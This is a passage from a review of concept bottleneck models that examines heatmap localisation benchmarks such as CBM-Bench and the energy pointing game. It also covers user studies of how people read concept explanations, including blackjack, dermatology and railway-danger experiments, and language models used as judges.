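The relation also fails if the head receives more than the concept values. A concept embedding model, for example, gives its head a whole vector for each concept. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, such a model's probability for the concept fell by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A heatmap of the concept's value could not show that the decision depended on the blurred part, because blurring it hardly changed that value.

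### What averaging over positions discards

Most image models average over positions to get one number per concept. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, each concept has a score e at each of 256 positions, and its value is the mean:

concept value = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₂₅₆) / 256

This average discards location, just as the class average for snow discards which husky had which probability. Shuffling the 256 scores across the picture wouldn't change the concept value. An average of 0.5 could come from a strong response in half of the picture or a moderate one everywhere.

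The head receives only the average, so ordinary training does little to make the model respond in the right place. A high snow score on the dog's back counts as much as one on the ground. The paper counts a hit if a 90 × 90 pixel window around the heatmap's peak touches the annotated part, which is lenient because the window covers about a sixth of the picture. A model trained only on concept and class labels scored a hit for 17.8% of bird concepts. Training it on annotated regions as well raised the rate to 98.4% and barely changed species accuracy (86.2% before and 85.9% after). On five other datasets, the hit rate rose from 33–65% to 84–100%, and accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points.

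Taking the highest score instead of the average preserves one position. Saralajew and colleagues did this in a model that computes each concept score from a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so they could trace each score to a specific patch without a heatmap method. When they trained the model on the voted bird labels, the highest-scoring patch was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is enough to identify the species and therefore its voted labels. When they trained it on the original labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

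If a heatmap for "striped wing" highlights the bird's head, it may accurately show that the model uses the wrong evidence.

### Training for location

Drawing regions by hand takes a lot of work, though the model in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* located concepts better than every earlier model tested, with hand-drawn regions for only 5% of its training images. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses none. It cuts each image into patches and uses CLIP to find the concepts that best match each patch. These matches guide the model as it learns a prototype for each concept, a list of numbers typical of patches that show it. Comparing the prototype with every patch gives a map of where the concept should be. A training penalty then pulls the concept's heatmap towards this map.

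Jeon and colleagues compared their model with the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues. First, they checked whether the brightest area of the heatmap contained a point that a person had marked on the relevant part. Then they blacked out the part and measured how much of the concept's score remained. The table shows three of their four datasets.

| Dataset | Marked point inside the bright area: label-free | Locality-aware | Score left after blacking out: label-free | Locality-aware |
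|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65% | 72% | 87% | 79% |
| ImageNet animals | 57% | 82% | 94% | 88% |
| Skin disease | 87% | 85% | 81% | 66% |

The first test favours the new model, because the training penalty acts on almost the same heatmap that the test measures. The second test is more independent, and its results are more modest. For the animals, the bright area contained the marked point far more often than before, but 88% of the concept's score remained after the part was removed, so the model must also have been using other parts of the picture.

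### The energy pointing game

Alshami and colleagues measure location in CBM-Bench with the energy pointing game, which gives the share of positive heat that falls inside the annotated region:

score = positive heat inside the region / positive heat in the whole picture

Suppose a wheel covers 10 of a picture's 100 positions, and the heat is 0.6 at each of those and 0.1 at each of the other 90. The score is 6 / (6 + 9) = 40%. If the heat were the same everywhere, the score would be 10%, the wheel's share of the picture.

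The table gives the scores for Grad-CAM heatmaps, with the percentage of concepts each model predicted correctly in brackets.

| Model | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft CBM | 28.0 (95) | 11.2 (99) | 6.4 (96) |
| Concept embedding model | 40.3 (96) | 14.5 (98) | 6.6 (96) |
| Minimal CBM (limits the information in each value) | 26.0 (72) | 17.4 (98) | 5.6 (77) |
| Autoregressive CBM (predicts concepts in sequence) | 37.6 (96) | 16.4 (98) | 7.4 (97) |
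| Stochastic CBM, correlations set for each image | 37.1 (96) | 13.5 (98) | 6.7 (96) |
| Stochastic CBM, the same correlations for all images | 34.4 (96) | 14.1 (98) | 6.2 (96) |

High concept accuracy doesn't guarantee a well-placed heatmap. On PartImageNet, the soft CBM has the highest concept accuracy and the lowest pointing score. On Pascal-Part, the minimal CBM predicts far fewer concepts correctly than the others, but its pointing score is at most 1.8 points lower than theirs.

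The scores should also be compared with those of an evenly spread heatmap. Alshami and colleagues list mask sizes for the training images, and the average part covers 5.4% of the picture in Pascal-Part and 7.3% in PartImageNet. The Pascal-Part heatmaps are therefore hardly better than uniform heat, and the PartImageNet heatmaps are about 1.5 to 2.4 times better. The bird scores look higher, but the only bird masks listed outline the whole bird, which fills roughly 12% of a photograph. If the test used these masks, heat on the tail would count as correct for "orange beak".

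Some of the scores are low because the heatmaps are coarse. The last grid of a ResNet50, the network in all six models, normally has 7 × 7 cells, each covering 2% of the picture. An eye in Pascal-Part covers about 0.3%, so even if all the heat were in the right cell, most of it would fall outside the eye. Kuroki and Yamasaki found a similar effect of size with their own method, which scored 23% for whole objects but 7% for parts.

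### When heatmap methods disagree

The score depends heavily on the heatmap method. Alshami and colleagues repeated the test with Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a finer map of pixels. For the soft CBM on birds, the score was 28% with Grad-CAM, 65% with Guided Grad-CAM and 22% with Input×Gradient.

The methods also produce different rankings of the six models from best to worst. The table gives the correlations between these rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

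| Dataset | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient | Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| PartImageNet | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.26 |

The 0.94 correlation is not surprising, because Guided Grad-CAM contains Grad-CAM. On Pascal-Part, the minimal CBM scores lowest with both of these methods and highest with Input×Gradient. Given the negative correlations, a ranking based on one heatmap method is weak evidence that one model locates concepts better than another. They don't prove that the methods systematically contradict each other, because with only six models a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the Pascal-Part scores are so close that small changes can reorder them. The finding that scores on Pascal-Part are low is more robust, since no model exceeds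 10% with any of the three methods.

A low score in the energy pointing game can mean either that the model used the wrong part of the picture or that the heatmap misrepresents what the model used, and the game can't distinguish between the two.

### Replacing one attribute with another

We can also test the model without a heatmap by changing the picture. The synthetic birds mentioned earlier, in which one attribute replaces another, come from the SUB benchmark.

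All six models in CBM-Bench reported the removed attribute (in 39–50% of the pictures) more often than the one that had replaced it (28–34%). Even a model that guessed "present" at a fixed rate, regardless of the picture, would report both equally often. Because the rest of the bird still looks like the original species, the errors again suggest that the models memorised lists of concepts. Other differences between the synthetic pictures and the training photographs could also account for some of the errors.

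Giving the concept labels more weight in training generally made the models better at detecting the new attribute but worse at detecting that the old one was gone. A model that simply predicted more concepts as present would produce the same pattern, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had become more sensitive to the attribute itself.

### Why heatmaps can't simply be averaged over a class

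Averaging concept values over a class makes sense because "harness" means the same thing in every photograph, whereas a position such as row 3, column 5 may show a harness in one photograph, a tail in the next and the sky in a third. If a harness covers 4% of each picture and is equally likely to be anywhere, the average heatmap is a uniform grey at 4% of full brightness, even if every individual heatmap is perfect. In practice, photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so the average shows a blob in the centre, as it did for the ships in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study.

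Averaging heatmaps over a class works better if the positions are first converted into something comparable, such as the share of each heatmap's heat that falls on the head, the body and the tail. Saralajew and colleagues' percentages for each body part are similar, and they revealed the reliance on the head. Like any class average, these shares can still hide sub-groups.

If nobody has annotated the parts, one can compare the content of the highlighted areas. Alshami and colleagues describe each area with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and average the similarity over all pairs of images that show the concept. On a scale where 100% means identical features, the models scored 46–52% on birds and 34–40% on Pascal-Part. A high score shows only that a model highlights similar content across images, so a model that always highlights the whole dog for "ear" could score well.

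### What a well-placed heatmap establishes

If the heatmap for "harness" highlights the harness, the features at that position raised the concept's value. But the value may not depend on the pixels there, because each position in a deep network can contain information from the rest of the picture. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* includes a training objective that makes a concept's value fall more when its own region is disturbed than when another region of the same image is. Dropping this objective changed the heatmaps' hit rate by at most 1.1 points on any dataset. But removing the concept's region from test images lowered the concept's value by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, in the model trained with the objective, and by only 0.10 to 0.84 in the model trained without it. Two models can therefore have similarly well-placed heatmaps but differ in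 how much they depend on the highlighted region.

A heatmap can also highlight the right place when the model is responding to the wrong property. Jeon and colleagues marked the wing's position for every concept about wings, so a heatmap for "striped wing" passes their test even if the model responds to the wing's colour. To test whether the model responds to the stripes, one would have to remove them and leave the wing.

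Finally, the heatmap doesn't show how much the concept mattered to the decision. Fur could have a perfect heatmap in every husky photograph and still contribute nothing. Editing the image can test every step from pixels to class. If replacing the snow around a toy husky with bare ground lowers the snow probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the husky score should fall by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, from 1.595 to −0.805, and the prediction should change to "wolf". If the score falls by a different amount, the edit must have changed other concept values too.

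## What do people conclude from concept explanations?

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still mislead its reader about the model. Researchers can detect this only by giving people a task that depends on understanding the model, such as predicting its next decision. Many studies only ask people which explanation they prefer or how well they feel they understood it, which is weak evidence of understanding. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had people play blackjack with advice from a model and then rate the quality of its explanations. With the more accurate of two models, players who saw its concepts gave an average score of 0.78 out of 1, the highest of any group. Players who saw only suggested moves, with no explanation, gave 0.74.

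### An AI that relies on the background

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people object when an AI relies on something irrelevant. Their 59 participants saw photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each with an AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" and five "concept images", other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. The AI has presumably used a feature if all five images share it with the photograph, and ignored it if it varies. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose which features it seemed to use.

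Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. Ideally, they would rate an AI that tracks a person's distance from the rails higher than one that always shows the same scenery. The scenery in these pictures was unrelated to the danger, and an AI that relied on it might fail at another location.

| Feature | Rating if all five images matched | Rating if only two or three matched |
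|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action, such as walking | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the one for the background is not (p = 0.10). A small average difference could hide two opposed groups, as the average for snow does among the toy huskies, so Müller and Klausing looked at each participant separately. For 40 of the 59 participants, the two background ratings differed by less than five points. Of the rest, 14 preferred the repeated background and five preferred the varied one.

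In some conditions, when the distance to the tracks varied, participants even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. An AI that had learned a shortcut would produce this pattern, because it would recognise the place and ignore how close the person was to the rails. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have wanted at least something to match.

The instruction video had warned participants that overly similar concept images cast doubt on an AI's robustness, so ignorance of the problem is not a sufficient explanation. Müller and Klausing think participants may have replaced the hard question of what the AI had learned with the easier question of whether a feature matters for danger, and ignored the background because it doesn't. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), an earlier study by Müller, found a similar preference for close matches. When the concept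 images showed people doing various things on the tracks, participants rated the AI as low as when every image showed the same wrong action.

The participants were novices, and they rated the AI but weren't asked to predict what it would do at another location. Other studies that Müller and Klausing cite found that concept explanations helped people notice when a model relied on irrelevant features. Those explanations usually showed the feature on its own, such as a watermark on a medical scan, whereas here people had to notice what repeated across whole scenes. A CBM that lists "snow" among its contributions makes the feature easier to notice, but the reader still has to conclude that a husky detector shouldn't depend on snow.

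### Decisions made with a concept model

Furby and colleagues tested CBMs as advisers, first with 12 dermatology experts. Each expert diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model suggested a diagnosis and showed its values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". The experts could change these values with sliders, which updated the model's diagnosis.

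The model was right about 70% of these photographs. When the experts left the sliders alone, they agreed with it 82% of the time, which Furby and colleagues interpret as too much trust. When they moved a slider, they had agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time, which the researchers consider better calibrated. But experts probably use the sliders when they already doubt the diagnosis. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also doesn't show that the experts agreed when the model was right. Diagnostic accuracy was 78.6% among experts who used the sliders and 78.0% among those who didn't.

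The experts made 93 changes to concept values, but only 14 of them changed the model's diagnosis. The changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but not the diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gives concepts different weights than people do.

The blackjack study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students. They played one game without help and 14 with a model. A move counted as correct if it was the best one according to a strategy guide. The table gives the percentage of correct moves, leaving out the groups that also saw heatmaps. On test data, the accurate model chose the right move 99% of the time and the inaccurate one 81%.

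| What players saw | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Move, concepts and sliders they didn't use | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Move, concepts and sliders they used | 83.8 | 84.3 |

Without any model, players chose correctly 74.4% of the time. Seeing the concepts raised both accuracy (p = 0.042) and agreement with the model (p = 0.036) compared with seeing only the suggested move. Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they tested only for an improvement. The usual two-tailed versions would give about 0.08 and 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Using the sliders did not significantly raise accuracy (p = 0.27 compared with players who had no sliders, and 0.195 compared with those who had them but didn't use them). The last two rows are also hard to compare because players chose whether to use the sliders.

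Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the hands where they moved a slider, compared with 77.1% of the others. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign of greater trust. However, the 86.7% counts agreement with either the model's original suggestion or a later one. Agreement with the original suggestion was 76.7%, almost the same as when players didn't move a slider. A player can adjust the concepts until the model recommends the move the player already had in mind, so the higher agreement may reflect changes in the model's suggestions rather than in the players' choices.

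The study measured agreement and good decisions, which people can reach without understanding the model. It included a group that saw only suggestions, which is needed to separate the effect of concepts from the effect of any advice. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) criticises earlier research on this point. One study it reviews had no group without AI support, no group that saw only the predicted label, and no group that saw concepts but couldn't change them. Its results therefore can't show whether the label, the concepts, or the ability to change them made the difference.

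### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how the length of an explanation affects its readers. They recruited 125 people online and gave them explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or with ten example photographs instead. For each of ten images, the groups given concepts ticked the ones they could see. A program used the ticks to compute scores for four classes, and the participants then guessed which class the model had chosen.

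| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Median time per image | Model's choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 28 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46 seconds | 63.6% |
| Ten example photographs | – | 12 seconds | 60.0% |

Random guessing would predict the model's choice 25% of the time. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues filled the last column with results based on the participants' ticks, not their guesses, by taking the class with the highest score according to those ticks. They used only images for which perfect ticks would give the model's choice, so every error in these rows comes from mistakes in recognising concepts. The study therefore shows that people recognise a smaller share of concepts when they have more to check. It provides weaker evidence about whether they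 understood how the concepts led to the class.

The study is best known for an upper limit of 32 concepts, which is based on participants' preferences. In a second part, participants saw a chart of how often explanations of different lengths gave the model's actual choice, and picked the length they liked best. Of them, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and performance had already dropped between 8 and 16, so there is no evidence of a threshold at 32. Reading a finished list of contributions is also less work than checking every concept against a picture.

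Later researchers have nevertheless shortened their explanations. Furby and colleagues cite the result as their reason for putting the concepts in a scrollable list, with only some visible at first. *Clarity* (2026) gives an example of how little a longer list can add. Annotators marked 13 concepts as present in a photograph of chaparral, a type of shrubland. One model selected 20 concepts, ten of them correct, and another selected 54, but only 11 of those were correct.

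### Heatmaps and their colours

Kim and colleagues ran an early test of heatmaps in the paper that introduced the TCAV score. They trained networks on photographs with captions written into them, so that they knew whether a network relied on the picture or the caption and could test whether people understood this correctly. Fifty people recruited online looked at heatmaps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption. Their ratings were right only 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The heatmaps explained class scores, though, and did not show where single concepts were.

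In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed 455 people 16 images each, with a heatmap for the model's prediction, and asked whether the prediction was correct. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, but their average confidence was 73%. They gave the same verdict on about two thirds of the images whether the prediction was right or wrong. This doesn't prove that they misread the heatmaps, because even a faithful heatmap may not reveal whether a prediction is correct, for example when it highlights the right animal but the model confuses that animal with a similar one.

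The study mainly aimed to compare colour scales, and every participant saw heatmaps in three: blue–white–red, a softer blue-to-red scale called Coolwarm, and Cividis, designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Labarta and colleagues also compared the 78 participants who reported a visual impairment with the other 377. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but the visually impaired participants were less confident and found the task harder. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the gap in confidence was 0.30 with blue–white–red, 0.52 with Coolwarm and, unexpectedly, 0.46 with Cividis, which was larger than with blue–white–red.

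These tests compare two groups of people within each colour scale, so they don't show which scale most people read best. The p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm also fit much smaller groups than the 377 and 78 people listed, so the ranking of the scales is uncertain. The safer conclusion is that designers can't assume a scale meant to be accessible will make a heatmap easier to use.

### Recognising a concept

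If an algorithm discovers the concepts, people first have to be able to tell what they are. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 58 participants. Each test image had one highlighted concept, and participants chose the best match from five candidates taken from the same class, with the option of choosing up to three or none. They then marked which candidates they recognised and described those in one or two words. ConEx uses a language model to propose concepts and an image model to find them, while the two methods it was compared with, ACE and MCD, find concepts but don't name them.

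| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | Similarity of descriptions of different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Participants said they recognised more of MCD's concepts than of ACE's, but they matched far fewer of MCD's correctly. Feeling that they recognised a concept was therefore a poor guide to whether they could identify it in a new picture, so the first two columns are both needed.

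This study tested whether participants understood the concepts, and didn't ask them to say what the network would do with them. In a second study, participants rated ConEx's concept lists for ten classes on a ten-point scale, and the lists averaged 8.3 for clarity and 8.5 for how well they fit the class. These ratings are hard to interpret because the study didn't compare ConEx with another method. On the same collection of photographs, the average ConEx concept appears in only 31% of a class's images. A list can therefore seem to fit a class very well even if most of the class's images lack any given concept on it.

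The user study of FaCT, a network whose class scores are exact sums of concept contributions, collected only ratings. Thirty-eight volunteers saw the ten images that most strongly activated each concept, with heatmaps, and rated how interpretable the concept was on a five-point scale. They rated FaCT's concepts well above the individual channels of a similar network without a concept layer.

The volunteers also saw some concepts without heatmaps, so the developers could measure how much the heatmaps helped. Ratings of concepts from early layers were about half a point higher with heatmaps. But this comparison includes only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without them. Some of those scores were probably low by chance and would tend to rise with a second group of raters even if the heatmaps made no difference, so the true benefit may be smaller.

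### Language models as judges of explanations

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026), in *CBX-Bench*, tried to replace the people with language models that can process images. To test this, they first collected human judgments on 300 photographs of birds, everyday objects and scenes, each explained with three CBMs. Participants saw the photograph, its true class, and two models' predictions with up to five top concepts each. They chose the more useful explanation or rated the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of the 900 pairs, giving 2,700 judgments.

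All three people agreed on only 31.4% of the pairs, counting both kinds of tie as the same answer. Two of the three agreed on 56.4%, and all three gave different answers on 12.1%. If people had picked at random among the two models and a tie, all three would have agreed on 11%. People therefore partly share preferences between explanations, but one person's preference is a weak predictor of what others will find useful.

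Five small language models then rated each explanation from 1 to 9, and Karadag and colleagues added up the scores. The table shows how often the order of the totals matched the human verdict.

| Human verdicts included | Agreement with the language models | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences | 70.7% | 50% |
| Clear preferences and ties | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| Clear preferences, all three people agreed | 83.3% | 50% |

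These figures are probably a little too high, because Karadag and colleagues tried three rating scales and two ways of combining the models, then chose the best combination using the same human judgments. Combining the five models didn't always help, since one model reached 57.5% on its own when ties were included. Asking a model to compare two explanations directly worked less well, and swapping their order changed the answer in 17% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. Larger models might come closer to the human judgments.

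Even when the language models' judgements closely match people's, they can only reproduce people's preferences. The models are instructed to judge whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance", and they see only the CBM's prediction and top concepts. Suppose a CBM recognises huskies by the snow and its explanation lists snow. The explanation would be faithful and useful to someone checking the model, but a judge looking for plausible dog features could give it a low score. A misleading explanation that listed ears and fur could score higher. Developers who optimised their models for this benchmark would be rewarded for explanations that match people's expectations.

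The benchmark measures something other than accuracy. On the everyday objects, the most accurate of five CBMs got 84.1% of images right but had the lowest explanation score, 0.37 out of 1. The model with the highest explanation score, 0.74, got 75.1% right.

### How readers may misread a class-by-concept grid

In these studies, people saw explanations of single predictions, single concepts or lists of concepts, but never a concept attribution map. The mistakes described here are inferred from how class averages work, with some indirect evidence from other experiments.

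A reader may take an average presence of 0.5 to mean that half of the examples have the concept. Among the toy huskies, this is true for snow but not necessarily for blue eyes. If the detector is biased, this interpretation can be very wrong, as it was for the red foxes in snow. No study described here tested whether people make this mistake.

People may also confuse presence with importance and conclude that the toy model recognises huskies mainly by their fur. This mistake is untested too, but two findings make it plausible. Müller and Klausing's participants seem to have judged features by their own sense of what matters, and fur seems relevant to recognising a dog. Furby and colleagues' experts often changed concepts that had little effect on the diagnosis, but some of those changes may have been deliberate experiments, so they don't prove that the experts expected an effect.

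Colours can mislead readers if each column has its own scale. The average contributions to the husky score are 0.75 for harness and 0.2 for blue eyes. If software gives the largest value in every column the darkest colour, both cells will look the same, and a reader may think that the two concepts matter equally. Labarta and colleagues varied the colours of single heatmaps, so their study doesn't test this. Related evidence comes from scatterplots, where the darkness of a dot sometimes shows a third quantity. *Are Average Estimates in Line Graphs Biased Toward Areas of Higher Variability?* (2026) reviews research in which people estimating the average position of the dots gave too much weight to the darker ones, so colour can affect a judgment to which it is irrelevant. Using one scale for the whole grid and printing the number in each cell would make readers less likely to think that harness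 and blue eyes matter equally.

Finally, a reader may apply the class average to a single example, a mistake called the ecological fallacy. For instance, they may see that snow's average contribution is 0 and conclude that snow contributed nothing to the classification of a particular husky. Researchers haven't tested whether readers make this mistake with concept explanations, but they have studied a similar one with charts about people.

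### Averages with and without the spread

*Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) compared two kinds of charts showing the wages of restaurant waiting staff. Bar charts showed only each group's average, while jitter plots showed the same averages along with a dot for every individual. Some participants saw groups labelled with letters, and others saw racial and ethnic groups. They rated how much they agreed with explanations that attributed the wage difference between groups to the people themselves or to outside circumstances. The study found that hiding the variation within groups can encourage stereotyping.

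This study is the closest evidence on whether a class average should come with its spread, and it favours showing the individual examples. It is a limited guide to concept grids because people have beliefs about ethnic groups that they don't have about huskies, and because it asked why groups differ, not what is true of one member. There appears to be no comparable experiment with concept averages.

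People may still misread the spread when it is shown. In *Fitting Bell Curves to Data Distributions using Visualization* (2023), participants estimated the mean and standard deviation of data from several types of charts. They tended to overestimate the standard deviation, except with boxplots, where they underestimated it. With bar histograms, their estimates of the standard deviation were off by 32% on average. Readers could still see the two groups of huskies in a histogram or a row of dots without estimating the standard deviation.

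The spread might distort how people read the average. *Average Estimates in Line Graphs Are Biased Toward Areas of Higher Variability* (2023) reported that people's estimates of a line's average are biased towards the parts where the line fluctuates most. A 2026 paper with almost the same title re-examines this claim, so it is not settled. Printing the average as a number avoids the problem because readers don't have to estimate it by eye.

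The toy classifier would make it easy to run an experiment on concept grids. One group would see only the average contributions for huskies, and another would also see a dot for every animal. Both would then look at a photograph of a husky in the snow and say whether the model would still classify it as a husky without the snow. The correct answer is no, because the score would fall from 1.595 to −1.105. They would answer the same question about a husky in a harness on bare ground. There the correct answer is yes, because removing the last trace of snow would lower the score only to 1.295. Readers who saw only an average of 0 for snow would have no reason to answer the two questions differently.
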